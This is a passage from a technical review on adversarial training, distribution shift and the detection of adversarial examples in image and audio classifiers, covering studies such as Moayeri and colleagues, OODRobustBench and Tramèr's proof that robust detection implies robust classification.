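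More direct evidence comes from audio. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that mostly contain one clear bird call and tested them on soundscapes from fixed field recorders, where birds sing over each other and background noise. They measured performance with cmAP, a score averaged over species. A species scores 1 when the network ranks every clip containing it above every clip without it. Training with attacks on the network's outputs raised mean cmAP over seven test sets from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt, a standard image network applied to spectrograms, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, which compares sounds with learned prototypes.

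The gains varied widely between test sets. On the noisy recordings of the PER set, AudioProtoPNet rose from 0.25 to 0.32, while on NBP, where ordinary training already gave 0.68, it didn't improve. Heinrich and colleagues also estimated how far each test set lay from its training data and found that larger shifts tended to come with larger gains. The rank correlation was 0.43 for attacks on the answers and 0.75 for attacks on the internal features. With only seven test sets, even a correlation of 0.75 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

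The attacks on the inputs may not have produced these gains. The method also perturbs the network's weights during training, which the ordinary baseline doesn't do, and this tends to make the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. The networks also remained easy to attack. They had trained with a budget of 0.1 on standardised spectrograms, yet when Heinrich and colleagues attacked their answers with a budget of 0.05 or more, every network scored below 0.01 on a measure of retained performance. The networks therefore lacked resistance to attacks of the size used in training, so such resistance can't explain the better field results. The perturbations may simply have worked as good data augmentation.

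### Why an attacker's budget can make spurious features useful

Moayeri and colleagues make the case against adversarial training with a linear model simple enough to solve. The inputs $X$ are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$, and some of their coordinates are core features while the rest are spurious. The target is a number,

$$Y=\langle X,\theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle+W,$$

where $W$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$ and $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ is zero on every spurious coordinate. The spurious features correlate with the core ones, but add nothing to a model that already has the core ones. Without an attacker, the best model ignores them completely.

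A model with weights $\theta$ predicts $\langle X,\theta\rangle$ and pays the squared error. An attacker who may add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ can shift the prediction by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$ (this is Hölder's inequality). The attacker can always push in the direction that enlarges the existing error, so the worst squared error on one input is

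$$\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2.$$

Without an attack, the error is a bell curve with variance

$$\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})+\sigma_w^2,$$

and its average absolute size is $c_1\sigma_\theta$, with $c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. Expanding the square, averaging and collecting terms gives the adversarial loss

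$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad c_2=1-c_1^2\approx0.36.$$

The model can lower this loss by predicting well, which makes $\sigma_\theta$ small, or by keeping the weight norm $\|\theta\|_q$ small, which limits how much the attacker can change the prediction. Spreading weight onto spurious features makes the prediction slightly worse, but it may also reduce $\|\theta\|_q$, depending on which norm limits the attacker.

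The table compares two models on an invented example with one core and one spurious feature. Each feature has variance 1, their correlation is 0.95, $\sigma_w=0.1$ and the budget is 0.5. One model puts a weight of 1 on the core feature, and the other splits that weight equally between the two features.

| Adversarial loss | Core feature only: weights (1, 0) | Split: weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
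| No attack | 0.01 | 0.035 |
| ℓ1 attack | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ℓ2 attack | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| ℓ∞ attack, spurious feature three times as large | 0.34 | 0.25 |

An ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget is shared between features, so the more an attacker changes the core feature, the less they can change the spurious one. Splitting the weight between the two features therefore reduces the attacker's leverage $\|\theta\|_q$ from 1 to 0.71 under ℓ2 and to 0.5 under ℓ1. An ℓ∞ budget limits each feature separately. An attacker who has changed the core feature by 0.5 can still change the spurious one by 0.5, so splitting the weight leaves the leverage at 1 and only makes the model's predictions worse.

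The ℓ∞ result depends on the scale of the spurious feature. If that feature is three times as large, the split model needs only a third of the weight on it to make the same prediction. A change of 0.5 in the feature then has a third of its former effect, and splitting the weight helps again. A strongly coloured background that fills most of a photograph may be large in this sense, while a faint texture is small.

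Moayeri and colleagues confirmed the pattern numerically with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 limits, a larger budget moved more weight onto the spurious features. For large ℓ1 budgets, the spurious share of the squared weights levels off at $(m-k)/m$, where $k$ of the $m$ features are core, because the model ends up weighting every feature equally. With 4 core and 12 spurious features, that share would be three quarters.

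They then broke the correlations by adding random noise to the relation between spurious and core features, and compared a model trained on all features with one trained only on core features. Either model could have the lower loss before the shift, but the model trained on all features consistently had the higher loss after it. The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate coordinates, as an object and its background roughly do, so it doesn't cover a spurious feature such as an image's overall colour, which is mixed into every pixel. It also concerns the loss averaged over the whole distribution, so it leaves out the effects of a limited training set.

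### Twenty networks and their backgrounds

To test the theory on photographs, Moayeri and colleagues compared twenty adversarially trained ImageNet networks, published by Salman and colleagues, with ordinary networks on five data sets. Ten of the twenty were trained against ℓ2 attacks and ten against ℓ∞ attacks. Each group of ten covered five attack budgets for each of two network sizes, ResNet18 and ResNet50.

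| Data set | What it tests | ℓ2-trained networks | ℓ∞-trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Household objects photographed in people's homes | Larger loss than clean accuracy predicts | Larger loss than clean accuracy predicts |
| RIVAL10 | Noise on the object or on its background, 10 classes | Relatively less sensitive to the object | Relatively less sensitive to the object |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Noise on core or spurious regions, 1,000 classes | Relatively less sensitive to core regions | No consistent change |
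| ImageNet-9 | Objects pasted onto backgrounds from other classes | 9 of 10 lose more than ordinary networks | 5 of 10 lose more |
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water and water birds on land | 10 of 10 lose more than ordinary networks | 6 of 10 lose more |

Moayeri and colleagues compared accuracy on two sets of ImageNet-9 images, one with backgrounds taken from other pictures of the same class and one with random backgrounds. Both sets paste objects onto new backgrounds, so the difference in accuracy isolates the effect of a matching background. When the backgrounds became random, the ordinary ResNet50 lost 9.7% of its accuracy, while the ResNet50 adversarially trained with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9%.

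Waterbirds is a harsher test because 95% of its training pictures show land birds over land or water birds over water, so a network can learn to classify the birds by their backgrounds. In the test set, half the pictures are mismatched. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, which left the features from adversarial training unchanged. The gap in accuracy between matched and mismatched pictures generally grew with the perturbation budget used in adversarial training.

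Adversarially trained networks are less accurate even on unshifted data, which complicates the comparison. Clean ImageNet accuracy was 75.8% for the ordinary ResNet50 and 56.1% for the one trained with the largest ℓ2 budget. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divided accuracy on shifted pictures by accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was roughly the same for all networks on common corruptions, which leave the link between object and background intact, but it was lower for the adversarially trained networks on ObjectNet.

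The ObjectNet result is less specific evidence about spurious features than the background tests are. Moayeri and colleagues treat ObjectNet as a shift in spurious features only, but its photographers also rotated the objects and used unusual viewpoints, which changes how the objects look. An adversarially trained network might misclassify a chair seen from below because of the viewpoint, regardless of the room it is in.

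The evidence is strong for ℓ2 training. Six further network designs gave similar results, and the largest ℓ2 budget increased the ImageNet-9 gap of a wider ResNet50 by half. For ℓ∞ training, the counts of five and six out of ten are about what chance would produce, and the twenty networks are too closely related to count as independent trials. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ training had no consistent effect on Salient ImageNet-1M because spurious features there are small in scale. With 1,000 classes, a small change to a background may be enough to suggest a different class. This explanation fits their theory, but they didn't measure the scale of the features. Some of the wider ℓ∞ networks relied less on backgrounds than an ordinary network, which the theory doesn't predict.

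Spurious features can also make a network harder to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures so that most pictures in five classes were redder and most in the other five greener. They trained networks without adversarial training and attacked them on test pictures with the same tints. Accuracy under attack rose as the link between tint and class grew stronger, and it rose by up to four times as much as clean accuracy. The tint added 0.25 to one colour channel, about 64 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so an attacker limited to changes of 8 steps could undo only a small part of it.

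The experiment bears on a common explanation of adversarial examples, that networks are easy to attack because they rely on spurious features. This may be true of the features the explanation usually concerns, which are patterns too faint for a person to see. But a bright tint or a large background is robust to small perturbations, and it fails as a cue as soon as the natural link between background and class changes.

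### When ℓ∞ perturbations reduce the reliance

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* limits the result of Moayeri and colleagues without overturning it. It studies a classifier with two features. The core feature always points towards the correct label, apart from Gaussian noise, while the spurious feature points towards that label in only a share $\zeta$ of the training examples. In the test data, the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time, so it is useless for prediction. The paper varies $\zeta$ and how easily each feature separates the two classes.

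Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the network does. The study replaces it with a procedure in two stages:

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Use that classifier to perturb every training example once, then train a second classifier on the perturbed data.

For linear models on synthetic data, ordinary adversarial training gave matching results.

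When the spurious feature separates the classes better than the core feature and nearly always agrees with the label, adversarial training with either ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations reduces accuracy on the balanced test data, which is consistent with Moayeri and colleagues' findings. But small ℓ∞ perturbations improve accuracy across a broad range of feature strengths when the spurious correlation is moderate, and they can also improve it under a very strong correlation if the core feature is easier to learn. The few improvements under ℓ2 in the experiments were scattered among settings that showed none, which suggests noise.

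A rough calculation shows how ℓ∞ perturbations could help. Suppose both features have size 1, and the spurious one agrees with the label in 75% of training examples. The core feature's average signal towards the correct label is 1, and the spurious feature's is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1 takes 0.1 from each, which is 10% of the core signal but 20% of the spurious one. Now suppose the spurious feature has size 3 and agrees with the label in 95% of examples. Its average signal is 2.7, so the same attack removes less than 4% of it, and the core feature becomes the less reliable of the two under attack. An ℓ2 attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier, so if the classifier relies mainly on the core feature, the attack damages that feature most.

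The two theories also differ in how much ordinary training relies on spurious features. In the model of Moayeri and colleagues, a classifier trained without attacks gives these features zero weight, so adversarial training can only increase reliance on them. In the newer model, the core feature is noisy and ordinary training already uses the spurious one, so adversarial training could reduce that reliance. Real networks are closer to the second case, since ordinary ImageNet networks also lose accuracy when backgrounds change. This could be why some of the wider ℓ∞ networks relied less on backgrounds, though no experiment has connected the two findings. The 2026 study used no photographs, because nobody has a good way to measure how separable the features of real images are.

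### Attacks on shifted pictures

When the pictures change, an adversarially trained network's resistance to attacks is a separate matter from its accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this resistance in *OODRobustBench*, running 60,700 adversarial evaluations on 706 networks. They took 187 of the networks from a public leaderboard and other published work and trained the rest.

The benchmark contains 23 dataset shifts and six threat shifts. In a dataset shift, the pictures have common corruptions or come from a new source, such as ObjectNet or artistic renditions of familiar classes, and the attack is the same kind as in training. In a threat shift, the pictures come from the ordinary test set, but the network didn't train against the attack. The table gives averages for networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with the norm shown.

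| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy lost, average of both kinds | 18 points | 31 points | 24 points |
| Lost under dataset shift | 18 points | 20 points | 27 points |
| Lost under threat shift | 18 points | 42 points | 22 points |
| Predicted ceiling under dataset shift | 66% | 71% | 43% |
| Predicted ceiling under threat shift | 52% | 35% | 52% |

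Some conditions reduced robust accuracy much more than the average. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, it fell by 30 points in fog, 32 under contrast changes and 38 on artistic renditions. A few methods were also unusually weak under particular conditions. HAT, for example, lost 46 points in Gaussian noise, where the average network lost 9. Li and colleagues could not explain these outliers from their general trends.

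They also report that networks with higher robustness on familiar pictures lose more of it under shift, and conclude that progress on the usual benchmark brings diminishing returns under shift. The loss is larger in percentage points but not as a proportion, at least between the best and weakest CIFAR-10 networks in their main comparison. The best network went from 70.7% robust accuracy to an average of 40.1% under the two kinds of shift, and the weakest went from 43.3% to 25.0%. The best lost 31 points and the weakest lost 18, but they kept 57% and 58% of their robustness respectively.

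A network's adversarial robustness on images from its training distribution predicts its robustness on shifted images well. For most dataset shifts, a linear fit explains more than 90% of the variation between networks. The fit is weaker for noise, fog, contrast changes, artistic renditions and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead networks. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely predicts robust accuracy under shift, so an engineer needs to run attacks on unshifted images before using the fit.

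Fitting the line also requires some labelled pictures from the new conditions. Li and colleagues found that unlabelled pictures may be enough. They attacked pairs of robust networks and recorded how often the two gave the same answer. Agreement on familiar pictures predicted agreement on shifted ones, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.99 on a newer version of the CIFAR-10 test set and 0.95 under impulse noise. Researchers had already used the same kind of agreement to estimate ordinary accuracy without labels.

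Li and colleagues got the ceilings in the table by extending each line to a hypothetical network with 100% robust accuracy on familiar pictures. On ImageNet, such a network would reach only 43% under dataset shift. For ImageNet pictures with fog, the slope is about 0.1, so ten more points of robust accuracy on familiar pictures go with about one more point in fog.

These ceilings are extrapolations. The networks that depart from the line tend to be the best ones, so the line is least reliable in the direction in which Li and colleagues extend it. In the threat-shift results, for example, a 2020 method called hypersphere embedding has 53.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the attack it trained with, and 46.2% against the six others. That second figure is only about six points below the 52% ceiling that the line predicts for a network that is perfect against the familiar attack. The 43%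 figure for ImageNet is better read as a forecast of what existing methods will reach if nobody changes them.

Most ways of improving robustness raise robust accuracy on both familiar and shifted pictures but change the relation between the two only a little. Extra training data, newer architectures and larger networks all had this effect under dataset shift. Under unfamiliar attacks, larger networks did worse than their robustness to the familiar attack predicted. The clearest exceptions were a few variants of adversarial training, whose robust accuracy under unfamiliar attacks was 9 to 16 points higher than predicted.

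### Attacks outside the training norm

Two of the six unfamiliar attacks are close to the training attack. One uses a larger budget in the same norm, and the other uses a different norm. The remaining four don't limit the change by an ℓp norm. ReColor shifts the picture's colours, StAdv moves its pixels slightly so that shapes bend, and PPGD and LPA limit the change by a learned measure of how different two pictures look to a person.

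Networks that do well against the training attack also tend to do well against other ℓp attacks, with an $R^2$ above 0.7 in every setting. For CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, the $R^2$ is close to zero for StAdv and LPA, so years of progress on the standard benchmark may have done little against either. Robustness to ReColor does rise with ℓ∞ robustness, probably because a small colour shift changes each pixel by a limited amount, roughly as an ℓ∞ attack does. StAdv bends shapes, and bending a shape by even a fraction of a pixel can change the values along its edges by far more than 8 steps.

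An ordinary adversarially trained ResNet18 had a robust accuracy of 49.4% against the training attack, 45.5% on average against the two unfamiliar ℓp attacks and 19.1% against the four others. Training on a different type of attack can reverse this ranking. A ResNet50 trained against perceptual attacks, with an extra penalty meant to help against unforeseen ones, reached 55.0% against those four but only 29.4% against the standard ℓ∞ attack. Li and colleagues warn that such comparisons are partly unfair, because this network's training included some of the supposedly unforeseen attacks.

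Even among ℓp norms, training against attacks under one norm does not fully protect against attacks under another. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe a trade-off in which training that improves robustness to ℓ∞ attacks typically reduces robustness to ℓ2 attacks. This is compatible with the strong correlation that Li and colleagues found across hundreds of networks. A better training recipe improves robustness under both norms, but for a given recipe the engineer still has to choose which norm to favour. To address the trade-off, Wang and colleagues train separate copies of a network, one for each norm and one for clean images, and repeatedly average their parameters.

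### Networks trained for new conditions

OOD generalisation methods usually train on data from several environments, such as photographs, sketches and paintings of the same classes, and try to learn what stays constant between them. Zou and Liu found in 2023 that networks trained this way had little resistance to adversarial attack, although a classifier that uses only stable features might be expected to give an attacker less to exploit. They tested six such methods and ordinary training on five standard data sets. Under a 20-step PGD attack, nearly all the networks scored close to 0% on four of the data sets, and none scored above 3% on those four. On the fifth, ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a spurious clue to the label, the best score was 10.7%.

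Two of the six methods, MAT and LDAT, use adversarial perturbations in training to improve OOD generalisation. On the three data sets that don't consist of handwritten digits, their accuracy under the same PGD attack was below 1%, about as low as the other methods. As with the bird recordings, perturbations that help a network in new conditions don't necessarily protect it from an attacker.

Li and colleagues found the same with two of the best methods for handling common corruptions. Under dataset shift without an attack, CARD-Deck had 83.5% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for the adversarially trained ResNet18. Under attack, CARD-Deck's accuracy was 1.0% on familiar pictures and 0.5% on shifted ones. PLAT, a method from Kireev and colleagues, scored 80.3% without an attack and 0.0% with one.

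Zou and Liu give a bound that separates what training can improve from what it can't. Suppose an engineer has data from $t$ environments $D_1,\dots,D_t$ and wants low robust risk in a new environment $T$. Write $R^{\mathcal{B}}$ for robust risk, and $d(P,Q)$ for the largest difference in robust risk between $P$ and $Q$ that any classifier of the chosen type can have. Leaving out terms that shrink as the number of training examples grows, the bound is

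$$R^{\mathcal{B}}_T(h)\;\lesssim\;\frac1t\sum_i R^{\mathcal{B}}_{D_i}(h)\;+\;\frac1t\sum_{i,j}\lambda_j^*\,d(D_i,D_j)\;+\;d(T,T_P).$$

$T_P$ is the mixture of training environments closest to the new one, and the $\lambda_j^*$ are its proportions. Adversarial training reduces the first term, and learning features that look alike in every environment reduces the second. The last term measures how far the new environment is from $T_P$. No training method can reduce it once the engineer has chosen the training environments and the type of classifier. A wider range of training environments can make it smaller, which is an argument for collecting more varied data before trying a more sophisticated loss.

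Two algorithms based on this bound, both of which include adversarial training, averaged more than 53% robust accuracy on the same data sets. But combining the two goals doesn't always work. Li and colleagues tested a network trained on several attacks with a method that treats each attack as a separate environment. Its robust accuracy under dataset shift was 26.2%, compared with 30.2% for ordinary adversarial training. They suggest treating groups of pictures as the environments instead.

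### Conditions for each result

Most of the apparent contradictions disappear once we separate the results by whether the shift breaks a correlation the network uses, which norm bounded the training attack, and whether the new data come with labels.

| Result | Where it holds | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Low robust risk guarantees low loss after a shift | Shifts that move each picture by less than the budget | Says nothing about new backgrounds or heavy fog |
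| Robust features transfer better | New tasks with labelled training examples | Doesn't show that the network copes with an unannounced shift |
| Adversarial training improves accuracy in new conditions | Bird recordings from the field | The training also perturbed the network's weights |
| Adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds | ℓ2 training, most clearly with large budgets | Mixed results for ℓ∞ training; costs accuracy only when the link between background and class changes |
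| ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features | Small budgets, with a moderate correlation or an easier core feature | Linear classifiers and synthetic data only |
| Robustness on familiar pictures predicts robustness on shifted ones | Most dataset shifts, with the attack used in training | Weaker in noise, fog and contrast changes; poor for most attacks outside ℓp norms |
| OOD generalisation methods give almost no robustness to attack | Methods that don't train against full-strength attacks | Adding adversarial training helps in some combinations and not in others |

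## Detecting adversarial examples as anomalies

A classifier that misclassifies an altered cat photo as a truck might still detect that something is wrong with the photo. For many uses that would be enough, because the system could then request another photo or refer the case to a person instead of acting on the wrong label. Researchers turned to detection, which looked easier, around 2016 and 2017, after most attempts to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly had failed. If adversarial examples are another kind of foreign input, the detectors built to flag house numbers should flag them too.

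### Are attacked pictures out of distribution?

In one sense, adversarial examples must be anomalies. Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that networks get far more attacked pictures wrong than ordinary ones, so the two collections can't come from the same distribution. But a distribution describes a collection, and the term doesn't fit a single picture well. They ask instead whether an altered picture still lies on the data manifold, the set of all pictures that the process behind the data could have produced. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, so the manifold is a thin surface in the space of possible images, and almost any small change to a picture moves it off that surface.

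Nobody knows exactly where the manifold of natural photographs lies, since lenses and file compression already alter photos slightly. Kindermans and Staats therefore made their own 60 × 60 grey images of random curves and had a network decide whether each curve crosses itself. A program draws each curve from a list of numbers, called its latent code. Changing the code always gives another genuine picture, and the program can work out the new correct answer. A network trained on 66 million of these pictures got 98.75% of new ones right.

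A pixel attack too small for a person to spot easily cut accuracy to 12.86%. When the attack could change only the latent code, which kept every picture on the manifold, accuracy stayed at or above 94.8% at all nine attack sizes tried. This restriction removed over 90% of the adversarial errors. Most of the remaining errors were on curves that lie close to the true class boundary and that people also find ambiguous.

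Kindermans and Staats then widened the manifold by adding Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.08$ to the training images. The noise has a typical length of 4.8, compared with 0.15 for the attack, so attacked images now fell well inside the region that training covered. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose to 92.84%.

The half-space formula makes this second result less surprising. A network that misclassifies 3% of noisy copies at $\sigma=0.08$ should have its nearest errors about 0.15 away, and an error rate that low seems attainable with 66 million clean examples. The noise-trained CIFAR-10 network of Ford and colleagues made far more errors, though its noise was stronger. Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that noise training works much less well on photographs. It also worked less well when they doubled the height and width of their own pictures, with an accuracy of 88.52% against an attack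 of the same strength per pixel. Earlier defences used generative models to try to learn the manifold of natural photographs, but attackers defeated them. Kindermans and Staats attribute these failures to the difficulty of learning the manifold rather than to the idea itself.

### Attacks that use real features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. A network in training uses any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for a person to see. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if

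$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho\quad\text{for some }\rho>0,$$

and robustly useful if it stays useful under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma\quad\text{for some }\gamma>0.$$

A useful but non-robust feature predicts the class in untouched pictures, but an attacker can reverse it within the budget.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they perturbed a cat photo slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a truck, then labelled it "truck". They did this for all of CIFAR-10, choosing the new labels at random, and trained a new network on the result. That network reached 63.3% accuracy on the normal test set of unmodified, correctly labelled images, compared with 10% for guessing.

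A harsher version gives every picture of a class the same wrong label, such as "deer" for all the cats. A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call every real cat a deer, but the fresh network still scored 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The perturbations must therefore carry information about the classes.

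This makes detection harder. If an attack adds faint patterns that real trucks have, the picture's features inside the network resemble a truck's, so a score computed from those features does little to distinguish the picture from one of a real truck.

The two accounts are compatible, though. A picture with the outline of a cat and the faint texture of a truck may contain only patterns found in real photographs, but combine them in a way that no real photograph does. Kindermans and Staats say that their results don't explicitly contradict the features account, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

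Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks exploit features of the data and how often they exploit a blind spot peculiar to one network, which they call an adversarial bug. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different random starting points. They then scored each perturbation by how much it changed the average answer of those four, from 0 for no change to 1 for a change as large as a real change of class would cause. A perturbation that scores near 1 must be using features of the data, while one that scores near 0 exploits an adversarial bug. On CIFAR-10, 64% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at a budget of 1 step, compared with 40% at 3 steps and 0.2% at the usual 8 steps.

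Bugs are much easier to spot than other adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to pictures attacked with a budget of 16 steps. The bugs, which were designed to fool only one network, went back to their correct label 86% of the time, while ordinary attacked pictures kept the wrong label 95% of the time. A detector that checks whether the label stays the same under such changes would therefore catch most bugs but few other adversarial examples. It would miss most attacks at a budget of 8 steps, because very few of them are bugs.

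### One detector for foreign and attacked pictures

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed the Mahalanobis detector for both jobs, as the title of their paper announces: *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Their justification for scoring a picture by its distance to the nearest class average starts from the softmax layer. Suppose the features $h$ of each class form a Gaussian cluster around their average $\mu_c$, all with the same covariance $\Sigma$, and let $\pi_c$ be the share of pictures in class $c$. Bayes' rule then gives

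$$P(c\mid h)=\frac{\pi_c\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)\big)}{\sum_k\pi_k\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k)\big)}.$$

Expanding the squares produces the term $h^\top\Sigma^{-1}h$ in every exponent. This term is the same for every class, so it cancels, leaving exponents that are linear in $h$, as in a softmax layer. A trained softmax classifier is therefore consistent with Gaussian clusters, although this doesn't prove that its features form them. Because of the cancellation, softmax can give a confident label to an input that is far from all the clusters but much closer to one than to the others. The input's distance score stays low, so distance can help detect it.

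With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the full Mahalanobis method flagged 96% of house-number images as out-of-distribution, while maximum softmax probability flagged 32%. When Lee and colleagues tuned the method on examples of each attack, its AUROC for detecting adversarial images ranged from 91.6% to 99.9% across four published attacks. When they tuned it only on the simplest attack, its AUROC on the other three ranged from 78.1% to 98.9%.

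They also tuned the detector on attacked images alone and then tested it on foreign ones. It caught 76% of house numbers instead of 96%. When the normal data were CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the figure fell from 92% to 42%. A detector tuned only on attacks can therefore still detect foreign images, but it misses many more of them.

In *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, Abbasi and Gagné (2018) tested whether training on unrelated images helps a network handle adversarial examples. They gave a CIFAR-10 network an eleventh class for rejects and filled it with pictures from unrelated CIFAR-100 classes. The network saw no adversarial examples in training. On pictures designed to fool a different network, an ordinary network misclassified 47.6%, while the network with the reject class misclassified 24.5%, rejected 30.5% and classified the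 other 45.0% correctly. Its accuracy on clean pictures was two points lower. Attacks made directly on it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 89% for the ordinary network. Those attacks took only two steps, however, and Abbasi and Gagné note that more steps can raise the success rate.

The four attacks that Lee and colleagues tested were also standard ones aimed at a classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already found that such tests establish little. They re-examined ten detectors from seven recent papers. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. All ten failed against adaptive attacks. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets. The statistical oddities that the detectors relied on were specific to particular attacks,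 and an attacker who wanted to avoid them could do so.

### From a detector to a classifier

The failure of ten detectors doesn't show that every detector will fail. Tramèr (2022) gave a more general argument in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proving that a good enough detector can be turned into a robust classifier.

Let $f$ be a classifier that may also answer $\bot$, meaning "rejected", and let $d$ measure the distance between pictures. Call $f$ robust with detection at distance $\varepsilon$ on a picture $x$ with label $y$ if

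$$f(x)=y\quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat x)\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every }\hat x\text{ with }d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon.$$

The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything. A classifier $g$ with no reject option must meet a stricter standard, which is to answer $y$ for every $\hat x$ within its distance.

Tramèr's theorem states that if $f$ is robust with detection at distance $\varepsilon$ on some share of pictures, we can build a classifier $g$ that is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ on at least the same share. The clean accuracy of $g$ is also at least as high as that of $f$. Given a picture $\hat x$, which an attacker may have altered, $g$ works as follows:

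1. Run the detector. If it accepts $\hat x$ and names a class, give that class as the answer.
2. If it rejects $\hat x$, search all pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and answer with the class it gives to that picture.
3. If there is no such picture, guess.

For the proof, take a picture $x$ on which $f$ is robust with detection, and let the attacker move it to $\hat x$, at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If $f$ accepts $\hat x$, its answer is $y$, because $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, the search in step 2 can't come back empty, since the original $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may find some other accepted picture $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality gives

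$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon.$$

So $x'$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and since $f$ accepts it, $f$ must call it $y$. Either way $g$ is right.

Engineers have long used the same reasoning to send messages over noisy lines. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because two flips never turn one valid message into the other, but it can correct only one. It decodes whatever it receives as the nearest valid message, so it reads 010 as 000. If two flips turn 000 into 011, it wrongly reads the result as 111. In Tramèr's analogy, the clean photo is the valid message, the attack is the noise, and $g$ decodes by looking for a valid message nearby.

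The converse holds too. From a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ we can build a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$, by rejecting every picture that has a differently classified picture within $\varepsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$ and the detector accepts the result $\hat x$. Then the classifier gives a single answer everywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$. The point halfway between $x$ and $\hat x$ lies in that region, and it is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is always right, so the single answer is $y$. (Tramèr states both theorems for any metric, but this step needs a halfway point. One exists for the norms that attack budgets normally use, though not in every metric space.)

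The factor of two can make a large difference to robustness. In experiments by Crawford and colleagues, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 61.6% robust accuracy at 8 steps and 14.2% at 16. If the first figure is accurate, the detector built from that network would be robust on 61.6% of pictures at 16 steps. It would also reject every clean picture that the network can't classify robustly, so clean accuracy could fall from the network's 87.8% to as low as 61.6%.

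### Fourteen detectors and what they imply

By the theorem, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8 steps on CIFAR-10 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4 steps, though the classifier may take longer to run. Reviewers would probably accept a report of such a detector but doubt a report of such a classifier, since the best comparable classifier at the time reached about 79%.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. He compared the robust accuracy that each paper claimed at some distance $\varepsilon$ with that of the best known classifier at $\varepsilon/2$. For 12 of the 14, the claim implied a classifier far better than any that existed. David Miller and colleagues claimed 75% for a CIFAR-10 detector they published in 2019, at straight-line distances up to 2.9, while the best classifier at 1.45 reached 30%. The results of Lee and colleagues implied 81% at 10 steps,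 where the best classifier had 59%. Classifiers have since improved, but in 2025 the best on RobustBench were still below 81% even at 8 steps.

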